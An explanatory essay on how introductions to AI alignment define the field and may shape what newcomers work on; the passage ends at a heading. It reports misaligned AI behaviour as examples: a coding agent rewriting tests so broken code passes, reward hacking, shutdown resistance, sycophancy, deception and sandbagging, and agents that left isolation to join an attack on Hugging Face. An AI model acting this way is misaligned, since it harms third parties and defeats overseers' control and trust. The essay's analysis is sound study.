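# How Introductions to AI Alignment Define the Field and Influence What Newcomers Work On

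## What introductions to alignment are and how they could affect newcomers

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend or value. Researchers disagree about how much that covers. Many people first learn about the field from an introduction, which here means a book, podcast, video series, guide or course that presents the whole field to newcomers. Anyone who writes an introduction has to decide what "alignment" covers, if only by leaving things out, and that choice might influence which problems readers later work on.

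### From first book to first job

Newcomers usually start with a book or some videos, then take a starter course, do a fellowship with a mentor, and get a job. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community sustains itself, opens with a fictional student who follows much of this route. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines more intelligent than people), follows online forums about AI and the future, and ends up building language models at a technology company. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends Robert Miles's YouTube channel, an interview podcast called AXRP, and several courses.

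The course stage is fairly new. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls taking four years to reach the forefront of the field and concluding that others needed a faster way in. Bernardi began running courses called AI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and, because of demand, co-founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. BlueDot has since trained more than 10,000 people. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* advertises a free 30-hour course, taken over six days or six weeks in online groups of about eight. BlueDot says it runs a "talent pipeline" in which staff scout for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads, and give some of them grants.

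Employers seem to approve of BlueDot's courses. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 people running organisations that work on advanced AI suggested ways to skill up, and the courses topped the list, ahead of several fellowships. One of those fellowships, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Of 61 course takers who answered a survey reported in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next.

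### Three areas of research

Fairness research is work on AI systems that treat groups of people unjustly. The standard example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. American judges use it to help decide whom to release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for African Americans than for white people, as *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) recounts. This means that, among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated a larger share of African Americans than of white people as high risk. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) sorts the technical remedies by where they intervene: on the data before training, on the model's parameters during training, or on its outputs afterwards.

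Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, or why it gave a particular output. A modern AI system learns its behaviour from data and stores it as a vast collection of numbers that no programmer wrote, so its makers cannot look up the reason for an answer. As an example of this research, 80,000 Hours cites a study of how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, learns chess. A branch called mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the computation a model performs. An engineer's blog post, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, likens it to reading a neural network's source code.

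Agentic risk is the risk that AI systems pursuing goals act against human wishes and resist correction. 80,000 Hours worries most about systems that would make and carry out plans that leave humanity without influence over the world. In the best-known illustration, a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised in 2003, a highly capable machine with the goal of making paperclips turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. It stops anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Researchers also test real models for the abilities such behaviour would need. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a former MATS trainee reports finding, with a colleague, that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, got better at deception when they prompted it to reason step by step.

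### Two communities

Two research communities formed around these problems. AI safety focuses on control and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics focuses on justice and the harms of deployed systems.

The safety community dates from the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote at length about existential risk from AI, Bostrom took up the subject at Oxford, and most academics considered it fringe. It gained a firmer footing in computer science in 2016, when Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, founded a centre for it at Berkeley and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into a research agenda (a set of problems and methods that a group pursues together). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list the agenda's five problems, which include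 reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Much of the community's funding came, and still comes, from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

AI ethics came out of older research on the social effects of technology. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues write in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that it gained momentum after deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a conference, FAccT. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh date both FAccT and AIES, the other main ethics conference, to 2018. That October, Chouldechova and Roth reported in *The Frontiers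 of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that fairness had gone from a niche topic to a major subfield in about two years.

The ethics and safety communities both want interpretability, but for different reasons. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers want the people affected by an automated decision to be able to understand it, while safety researchers want to audit the model's hidden workings. A rejected loan applicant would need a different explanation from an engineer looking for concealed goals. "Alignment" is harder to place because, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes, it sometimes counts as a third community and sometimes as part of either of the other two.

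### What a claim of steering requires

The author of an introduction can therefore use a merged framing, which presents fairness, interpretability and agentic risk as parts of one problem, or a separated framing, which presents agentic risk as a problem of its own, apart from fairness and other harms of deployed systems. To claim that this choice steered a reader towards a problem is to claim four things:

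1. The person met the introduction before choosing what to work on.
2. The person adopted its definition of alignment, which takes more than finishing the book.
3. The person chose a different problem because of that definition.
4. The person would not have chosen that problem anyway.

An introduction's effect on a newcomer is the difference between what that person did after reading it and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to estimate the effect by comparing people who are otherwise alike or by asking people to guess what they would have done.

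Counting the readers who work on problems that fit a book's definition of alignment can overstate the book's influence, because some would have chosen those problems anyway. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of 100 readers adopt the definition, a fifth of those go on to work on a problem that fits it, and half of that last group would have done so without the book. A survey would find ten people who hold the definition and work on a matching problem, but only five would be doing so because of the book.

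Personal testimony usually covers the early links between an introduction and a newcomer's choice of work, but leaves the last one unsettled. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* reports that the unit on mechanistic interpretability "changed what I'm working on", and names the project that followed. Testimony is rarely more direct than this. But the writer, an engineer, already had a software background and had done some reading on AI safety, and might have found the same topic a few months later without the course. It is also unclear whether the change came from a definition of alignment or from an appealing account of one technique.

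An introduction can also have a recruitment effect, which is an effect on whether someone enters the field at all. A steering effect is an effect on which problem an entrant works on. An introduction can recruit someone without steering them. For example, a payroll programmer who has never thought about AI might watch a video series and take a job at a safety organisation, when they would otherwise have kept writing payroll software. As an example of steering, a doctoral student already set on studying the harms of AI might plan to look at racial bias in lending, but switch to testing whether AI agents resist being shut down because a book defined alignment as only preventing loss of control.

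Selection can be mistaken for either of these effects. Someone who has worried about runaway AI since school might choose a course because its syllabus is about runaway AI, then work on the problem afterwards. The course didn't change what they work on, but the records look the same as if it had. Programmes also select when reviewers favour applicants who already describe the problem in the programme's terms.

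Whether an introduction recruits or steers someone depends on how the field is defined. The student who gave up lending was recruited if the field is AI safety alone, but steered if it includes all three areas, as it does here, because the student was already working in one of them. Some real cases are easier to classify. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on conversations with eleven people, includes three who credit *Superintelligence* with influencing their decision to work on AI safety. Stephen Casper moved from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning after reading it. Alex Turner, who was already doing a doctorate in AI, changed his topic and supervisor. Both look like recruitment, and neither account shows that the book's definition determined which safety problem he worked on next. The post also warns of survivorship bias. People who read *Superintelligence*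 and chose other careers would not have been among the eleven.

According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 of the course's 342 alumni were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they started. Of the 105 new entrants, 20 had expressed no interest in working in the field when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would be working elsewhere without the course. The other 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and equipped them to do more in those roles. BlueDot was judging its own course, partly from what alumni told it, so its estimate of how many people the course brought into the field may be too high. These figures also don't show which problems the 105 took up, which matters because the field was so small. 80,000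 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022, so moving a few dozen from one problem to another would have visibly changed what the field did.

### Other reasons people end up on a problem

Even newcomers who read an introduction with an open mind may choose a problem for reasons unrelated to how the introduction defines alignment. The main other influences are the available mentors, jobs, and funding, the newcomers' existing skills, and how easily the work leads to publications.

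Several of them appear in the career of the trainee who tested GPT-3, which *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes. The trainee applied to a wide range of MATS mentors, chosen largely by who might say yes, and worked on what the mentors wanted done. The trainee then became interested in mechanistic interpretability, in part because it looked like something a software engineer could get into. It went badly, but the trainee had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project and so stayed with it, mostly doing engineering tasks for a stronger researcher. Then the British government set up an AI task force with £100 million in funding, and the trainee took a job there testing models. The closest thing to a framing effect in this account is the ambition, common among the other trainees, to "solve the alignment problem". It led the trainee to spend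 a lot of time on mathematics, which the trainee came to see as a mistake.

Mentors most obviously influence people at the start of their careers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about what keeps them from doing studies with human participants. Some interviewees had advisers who opposed such work. One doctoral student described slipping the important questions into a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research. Mentors can also draw students toward a topic. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why so many of their colleagues took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

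Funding also influences which problems researchers work on. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder close to effective altruism and the main backer of Transformer, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the interpretability boom partly on grantmakers' preferences. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed lost a major grant and had to drop a fully planned study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

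The influence of introductions is hard to separate from that of jobs and skills. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers to aim for experimental work and very strong mathematicians to aim for theory, and warns that theory has fewer openings. An engineer who follows that advice is in some sense guided by an introduction, but would quite likely have chosen experimental work anyway. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs that are open, which suggests that a fair number do the reverse.

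The evidence on publishing is more mixed. One interviewee told Bo et al. that a colleague wanted to give up large studies of people and go back to building benchmarks, because a benchmark yields a good result in a few months. But the survey respondents rated the effect on publications at only 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Those ratings concern one kind of method, so they are at best a hint about how people choose problems. A former OpenAI employee also told Transformer that the review of papers before release affects which projects people are willing to start.

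If mentors, jobs, funding, skills and publishing determine what newcomers work on, two newcomers who are alike in all five should end up on the same problem whichever book they read first. If introductions steer newcomers, two such people who read different books should end up on different problems. Assigning introductions at random would be the cleanest test, since chance would balance the five factors and remove selection as well. Without random assignment, a study has to measure each factor in addition to recording who took which course and where they work now.

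## What "alignment" is taken to include

Researchers define alignment in many ways, and some write papers on it without defining it, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the differences to what people are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with. For example, alignment could mean making a chatbot's answers match its developer's instructions, or making a bank's whole lending process, staff included, meet a standard of fairness.

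The term used to be narrower. Jha and colleagues recount that it was first used in work on highly advanced future AI. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, and academics and companies later adopted it for other purposes.

### What the main definitions cover

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a deliberately narrow definition. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is still aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano called this "intent alignment" and gave the paperclip machine as the stereotypical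 failure.

Christiano leaves out the problem of working out what is right, along with other problems that seem less urgent and probably need different techniques. He also leaves out security measures, such as locking an AI in a secure computer, because they contain an AI with the wrong motives without giving it better ones.

Christiano concedes that nobody knows quite how to apply words like "trying" to an AI system. Its motives needn't match the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but most people aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much current research therefore uses a behavioural working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as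 intended". Behaviour is easier to test than motives, but an AI that behaves well only while people are watching would pass such tests.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell describes a "standard model" of building AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Problems arise when people "perhaps inadvertently, imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own" (Russell, quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, 2021). King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. A more capable machine makes this worse because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have reason to learn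 from them and to let people switch them off.

Russell's "our own" leaves open who "we" are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes this the central question, asking "what—or whose—values" AI systems should align with. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to get a system to act reliably on a set of values, and a normative part, how to choose them. Gabriel doubts that the technical part can be solved first and the values loaded later, as some people hope, because the technique may limit which values can be chosen. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That suits moral theories that maximise something, such as total happiness, better than theories that give people rights nobody may trade away.

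Gabriel considers six things an AI could align with:

- **Instructions:** It does what I tell it to, which is how Midas got into trouble.
- **Expressed intentions:** It does what I mean, but I may mean to do harm or be badly informed.
- **Revealed preferences:** It does what my behaviour suggests I prefer, but people act on addictions and prejudices.
- **Informed preferences:** It does what I would want with full information and clear reasoning, which still allows me to want to hurt someone.
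- **Interests:** It does what is objectively best for me, even if that is unfair to other people.
- **Values:** It does what is morally right by the standards of a person or a society, so somebody has to choose the standards.

Gabriel favours aligning AI with values. Because people disagree about morality, he aims to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the one true moral theory.

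In its broadest use, "alignment" covers any gap between what a system does and what people intend or value. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the usual wording, ensuring that AI systems act "in accordance with human intentions or values", and argues that this is a class of problems rather than a single one. These problems can include bias. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe racially biased parole recommendations, and facial analysis that works poorly for women and non-white people, as "social value misalignment". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists biased systems in policing, healthcare, mortgage lending and employment as value misalignment that has already happened.

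The broad use of "alignment" can become a catch-all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that after almost any harm, someone can say that nobody intended it and call the system misaligned. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, but if language models later did severe damage, a definition based on outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. Großmann proposes judging a system against a target that people set beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

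A biased model can still be called misaligned, provided that someone states the standard first, but the standard will involve judgement. Großmann cites a debiasing effort that removed a language system's association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first association was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

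### Safety as the prevention of any harm

An introduction can define alignment narrowly and still present a broad field, because alignment and safety are different. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats alignment as a requirement people place on a system, and argues that it should not count as a subset of safety. A crop sprayer, for example, can do exactly what its owner intends and still poison the neighbours.

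*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad view of the field called the Safety Conception. Under this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That includes work on biased hiring, leaked personal data and AI-assisted bioterrorism. Some research on AI and ethics falls outside the definition, such as work on when using AI to exercise power is legitimate, or on how AI could help people flourish.

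Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but that the field often works differently. One trend is to define AI safety by catastrophe. An influential paper defines the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and the website AI Alignment Forum gives the danger that powerful misaligned AIs pose to civilisation as the reason it exists. Defining the field this way makes bias and privacy look marginal. The other trend is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. That would exclude much work on catastrophe too, including Bostrom's theoretical arguments and proposals to license large AI models.

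Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want one that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce the harm AI does.

Their first premise is that typical projects have harm prevention in common. A philosopher's argument about whether intelligent agents would seek power has little to do with software that flags unusual inputs, except that both are meant to prevent harm. They argue that the common aim can't be preventing catastrophe, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. Separating small harms from large ones would also hide their shared causes. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material.

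The other premise is that a research community will prevent more harm if it chooses projects and expert advisers purely on how much harm they are likely to prevent. A community that considers only future catastrophes, or only engineering methods, will reject some good projects without comparing them with others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that work on existing systems is easier to check, and that a company could talk about future catastrophe while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences.

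They also address the worry that work on preventing catastrophe would lose out. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, and that the community will still put it first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't prevent more.

A more serious objection is that the concept becomes too broad to be useful. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) note that safety engineers have usually used "safe" to mean free from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In AI, the word has since expanded to cover social injustice, human extinction and milder harms to emotional wellbeing. By that standard, runaway AI and bias are both late additions. They quote a journalist who compares this expansion to asking America's workplace-safety regulator to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well.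 If everything is a safety issue, they warn, the concept could become "operationally meaningless", and companies could present general improvements in their models as safety progress. They don't conclude that the expansion is bad overall, partly because it pushes people to state which harms they mean.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that their definition does exclude some research, but this does not show that a single field could handle everything the definition includes. Their ideal community can also tell in advance roughly how much harm each project would prevent, which real communities cannot. A funder choosing between an audit of hiring software and a study of deceptive AI has no agreed way to compare them, and might do better with a separate budget and specialist reviewers for each. The argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a type of harm in advance, but a weaker reason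 to put everyone in the same team.

### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular systems. Most of the verdicts below come from applying the definitions, not from the writers themselves.

Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model ranks women lower because past recruiters did. Christiano doubts that it means much to ask whether a system is aligned if it can't recognise its operator, and a program that only scores CVs can't. On Russell's account, the fault is that the model's objective was to reproduce old decisions, while the company wanted good employees. If the company wanted to keep women out, though, the model's objective would match the company's and conflict only with other people's values. Gabriel's list includes revealed preferences, and the model is faithful to the recruiters', but Gabriel warns that such data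 can reflect entrenched discrimination.

Another example is a chatbot that agrees with whatever its users say because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Bo and colleagues note that researchers have begun to study it in large experiments with human participants. If the chatbot flatters people because it has wrongly concluded that they want flattery, it has made the apples mistake and is aligned in Christiano's sense. If it seeks approval despite having information that they want honest advice, it is misaligned. The answer also depends on whether the operator is the user or the company, which may be happy for users to keep coming back. Under Gabriel's scheme, the chatbot may satisfy users' revealed preferences while damaging their interests.

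A simpler case is a coding agent that is asked to fix a bug and instead rewrites the tests so that the broken code passes. Gabriel gives an older example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Both systems fit Russell's description of a machine pursuing the wrong fixed objective. Under Christiano's definition, an agent that honestly misunderstood its instructions could still count as aligned, but such a misunderstanding is hard to believe of an agent that can read the programmer's request and understand what tests are for.

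The last case happened in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside the scope of their tasks, METR reports. Because they recognised this, the apples defence does not apply. If OpenAI had ordered the attack, the agents would have been aligned with their operator in Christiano's sense, but Hugging Face would have been no better off. Gabriel's fair principles would presumably still forbid the attack.

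| Case | Christiano | Russell | Gabriel | Broad use | Harding and Kirk-Giannini (safety, not alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring model | Question hardly applies | Misaligned, if the company wanted the best candidates | Misaligned, if fair principles forbid the bias | Misaligned | Work to prevent it is AI safety |
| Flattering chatbot | Depends on what it is trying to do | Misaligned, if people wanted honest answers | Misaligned, if flattery harms users | Misaligned | AI safety, if the work aims to prevent harm to users |
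| Coding agent that games its tests | Misaligned, unless it misunderstood the request | Misaligned | Misaligned, because it ignores the programmer's intention | Misaligned | AI safety, if the work aims to prevent harm |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Work to prevent it is AI safety |

Everyone can agree that the OpenAI agents are a case of misalignment, so using them as the main example commits an introduction's author to little. The treatment of the hiring model reveals more about how the author defines the field. An author who uses Christiano's definition has a reason to leave the hiring model out and adopt a separated framing. The broad use of "alignment" groups it with the attack on Hugging Face, which is a merged framing. Russell's definition could support either framing, depending on whether the author stresses badly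 chosen objectives in general or the danger of very capable machines pursuing them.

### Interpretability fits either framing

Interpretability is a method rather than a kind of harm, so it isn't one of the four test cases, but it could help with all of them. Researchers might look inside the hiring model to see whether it infers an applicant's sex from the name of a school. They might check whether the chatbot represents a user's claim as false while agreeing with it, or whether the coding agent was planning to cheat before it touched the tests. With the OpenAI agents, they could look for signs of an attack before it began.

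Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe interpretability and several other central topics as "largely agnostic" about the kind of risk involved. Interpretability is most useful where watching a system's behaviour isn't enough. For example, a deceptive model may behave well during a test. Some definitions of discrimination also depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions, so two models with identical outputs could differ in whether they discriminate.

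An introduction with a merged framing can present opaque models as part of the alignment problem, as Gabriel and Ghazavi do when they list opacity among the things that make it hard to align AI with social values. An introduction with a separated framing can present research on opacity as a way to catch an AI that is hiding its goals. Both descriptions are accurate. The closest this research comes to a purely ethical use is explaining a decision to someone affected by it, such as a rejected loan applicant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such an explanation can be valuable even if it prevents no harm, but by their definition it would then not be AI safety.

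Working on interpretability is a poor clue to whether an introduction steered someone, because interpretability can be used to study different problems. Two people who read books with opposite framings could join the same interpretability team, and one person could move from studying bias to studying deception without changing job title. A researcher tracing an introduction's influence would need to know what each person was using interpretability to find.

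### What a newcomer would count as progress

Suppose a newcomer finds a way to make a chatbot invent fewer facts. Someone who learned that alignment means AI behaving as intended would call this alignment progress, but someone who learned Christiano's definition usually wouldn't, because the chatbot has become better informed or more careful without becoming more inclined to do what its operator wants. Someone mainly worried about an AI takeover might call it a setback. Jha and colleagues explain that the improvement could come with the model being more aware of its own situation, which would help a misaligned model scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform in tests. This is only a possibility for now, and they leave the size of the effect as a question for experiments.

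Jha and colleagues give another example, in which developers train a model so that its written reasoning doesn't offend users. The reasoning looks better, but the bad behaviour may continue while the model learns to hide its intent. They conclude that no single ideal of alignment can unite the competing ones, since progress towards one can undo progress towards another. That conclusion seems too strong, because a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and both effects still matter to the same doctor. But the examples show that a newcomer can't assume that progress on one kind of alignment is progress on the rest.

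The definitions also suggest different projects. A newcomer who adopts Christiano's might study how training affects an AI's motives, or how to tell whether it is really trying to help. Russell's readers would want to replace fixed objectives, perhaps with machines that learn what people want by observing them, and would see little progress in a system that got better at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Gabriel's readers could count a fair procedure for choosing a chatbot's principles as progress even if no code changed, and might need political philosophy more than programming. A newcomer persuaded by Harding and Kirk-Giannini would compare projects by the harm they prevent, and could move between hiring bias and deceptive AI without leaving the field.

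The broad definition gives newcomers the least guidance about what to work on. If alignment is whatever brings a system closer to what its developer intends, then ordinary product improvements count, because developers generally intend their products to work. A newcomer could spend years making a chatbot follow formatting instructions, and that would be alignment work in this sense. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic who says that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise" because of financial incentives.

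If definitions do influence people's choice of projects, the effect should be easier to detect with a narrow definition. A student who accepts Christiano's definition has a reason to drop a project on biased lending, or at least to stop calling it alignment. The broad definition allows almost any project, so an introduction could teach it successfully without changing what its readers work on.

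## How popular books define the problem

The best-known book to treat AI safety and fairness as one problem is *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the science writer Brian Christian. When Christian began working on it full-time in 2016, Bostrom had recently warned of existential risk in *Superintelligence*, and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil was warning of unfair algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (#92), Christian recalls suspecting that safety and fairness researchers were working on "the same project". About half the people he suggested this to disagreed.

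Grabb's (2024) review for forensic psychiatrists, *The Alignment Problem*, gives Christian's definition of the problem as how to get AI models to learn human norms and values, understand what people mean and, most of all, do what people want. This broad use of "alignment" covers a biased parole tool as well as a superintelligent machine.

### From predictions to rewards to values

The book opens with "Prophecy", which is about systems that make predictions for people to act on. Christian describes how Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and how face recognition works worse for minorities, who are by definition scarcer in the data. The history behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, goes back to 1927, when Illinois tried to predict who would violate parole.

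The chapter on transparency contains the book's best example. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatics with pneumonia did survive more often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, realised that a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same rule, in a form nobody could see.

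"Agency" covers systems that act for themselves. Christian explains reinforcement learning through the history of psychology, including B. F. Skinner's attempt to teach a pigeon to bowl. The pigeon never swiped at the ball, so Skinner rewarded it first for looking at the ball, then for each closer approximation of a swipe. Programmers also reward intermediate steps, which can produce behaviour they didn't intend. In the 1990s, Danish researchers gave a virtual cyclist points for moving towards a destination. Christian told 80,000 Hours that they found it riding in circles, because it gained points on half of each lap and lost none on the other half. The remedy is to tie the points to positions, so that moving away loses exactly the points that moving closer earned and a full circle earns nothing.

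Another story in "Agency" is closer to what safety researchers worry about. Two computer scientists, David Ackley and Michael Littman, simulated creatures that inherited their likes and dislikes and learned from experience how to satisfy them. Creatures that liked trees did well only while they were still bad at acting on that liking, because trees hid them from predators. As they grew older and better at getting what they liked, they stopped leaving the trees and starved.

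"Normativity" is about systems that work out what people want without a written objective. A good driver goes fast, but not much over the limit, and keeps to the centre of the lane unless there is a cyclist. Nobody could list every such rule, so an engineer might prefer to tell the car, "Watch how I drive." Christian covers imitation, then inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In one experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour by repeatedly choosing which of two clips looked more like a backflip. A system could also treat the objective it receives only as evidence of what its designer wants, and check with the designer in unfamiliar situations. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review by the military lawyer Benjamin Zeskind, highlights a related precaution, that a system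 in doubt should avoid irreversible actions.

Christian told 80,000 Hours that he used stories to lead readers to the conclusion on their own, rather than making the case as a debate. Readers could therefore adopt a merged framing without having weighed an argument for it.

### The stand-in objective

The three parts share the claim that an AI system optimises a stand-in for what people want. People often can't measure what they care about, so they pick something measurable that usually goes with it. For instance, nobody can observe every crime, so the designer of a parole tool has it predict arrests. The Danish researchers wanted a cyclist that reached its destination, and rewarded it for progress. Christian said in the interview that such a stand-in is usually pretty good, but "you optimise it at your peril".

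Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a free textbook from 2024, explains why the peril grows with the optimisation. A stand-in may track the real goal well until somebody pushes hard on it, and then the link weakens or even reverses. The classic case is colonial Hanoi, where officials paid for rat tails and ended up with more rats. Hendrycks gives three reasons why designers can't simply choose a better stand-in:

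- Simple measures leave things out. YouTube recommended videos by how long people watched, and some creators responded with misleading titles and more extreme content.
- Supervisors see only so much. Human judges trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by comparing clips, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera.
- Circumstances change. After a robbery a bank improves its defences, and the robbers change their methods.

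One way to test Christian's analogy is to ask whether a system does more harm as it gets better at its task. If it does, fairness and safety researchers are studying the same mistake. YouTube's recommendations meet this condition, and a parole tool can too. If police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests more accurately reproduces that disparity more faithfully.

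Face recognition is different because its errors on dark-skinned faces come largely from having too few of them in the training photos, and training on more varied photos improves it. Calling average accuracy a stand-in for accuracy on every group would preserve the analogy, but it would also let us blame almost any error on a stand-in, which makes the claim much less informative.

The dispute over COMPAS is a harder case, because people wanted two things that no tool could deliver together. ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend. The company behind it replied that a high score meant much the same risk for both races. Suppose a tool is equally reliable for two groups of 100 people, in that 80% of those it flags go on to reoffend and it catches 80% of those who do:

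- In a group where 50 people reoffend, it flags 50, of whom 10 do not reoffend. It has wrongly flagged 20% of the 50 people who stayed out of trouble.
- In a group where 20 people reoffend, it flags 20, of whom 4 do not reoffend. It has wrongly flagged only 5% of the 80 people who stayed out of trouble.

A tool can't equalise all these figures unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A better stand-in would not change this, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Christian follows the dispute as far as that choice.

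The analogy also fits conflicts of interest poorly. In the interview, Christian said that the world's largest problems, including climate change, are in essence alignment problems. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that everyone already knows that maximising profit harms the climate, and that it continues because some groups benefit and keep winning the political fight. Christian conceded the point. The same objection applies to much of what fairness researchers study. Screening software that turns away poor families, for example, may be doing exactly what the landlord who bought it wants.

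The biggest difference between simple models and more advanced AI systems is agency. Christian's example of a parole tool has six parameters, so it can't detect a plan to correct it, let alone interfere. In 2021 Christian thought deception lay some way off. He worried more about systems that, like a bullshitter, produce whatever works without regard to the truth, and he expected a "long slog" of ordinary misunderstandings first. That period turned out to be fairly short, since the 2026 attack on Hugging Face can't be explained as a misunderstanding.

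The analogy therefore shows that very different systems can go wrong for similar reasons, but it is weaker evidence that the same people could fix them. Someone might repair a parole tool by changing what it predicts and persuading a court to accept the new version, but nobody yet has a reliable way to change the aims of a capable agent that hides them.

### How readers received Christian's book

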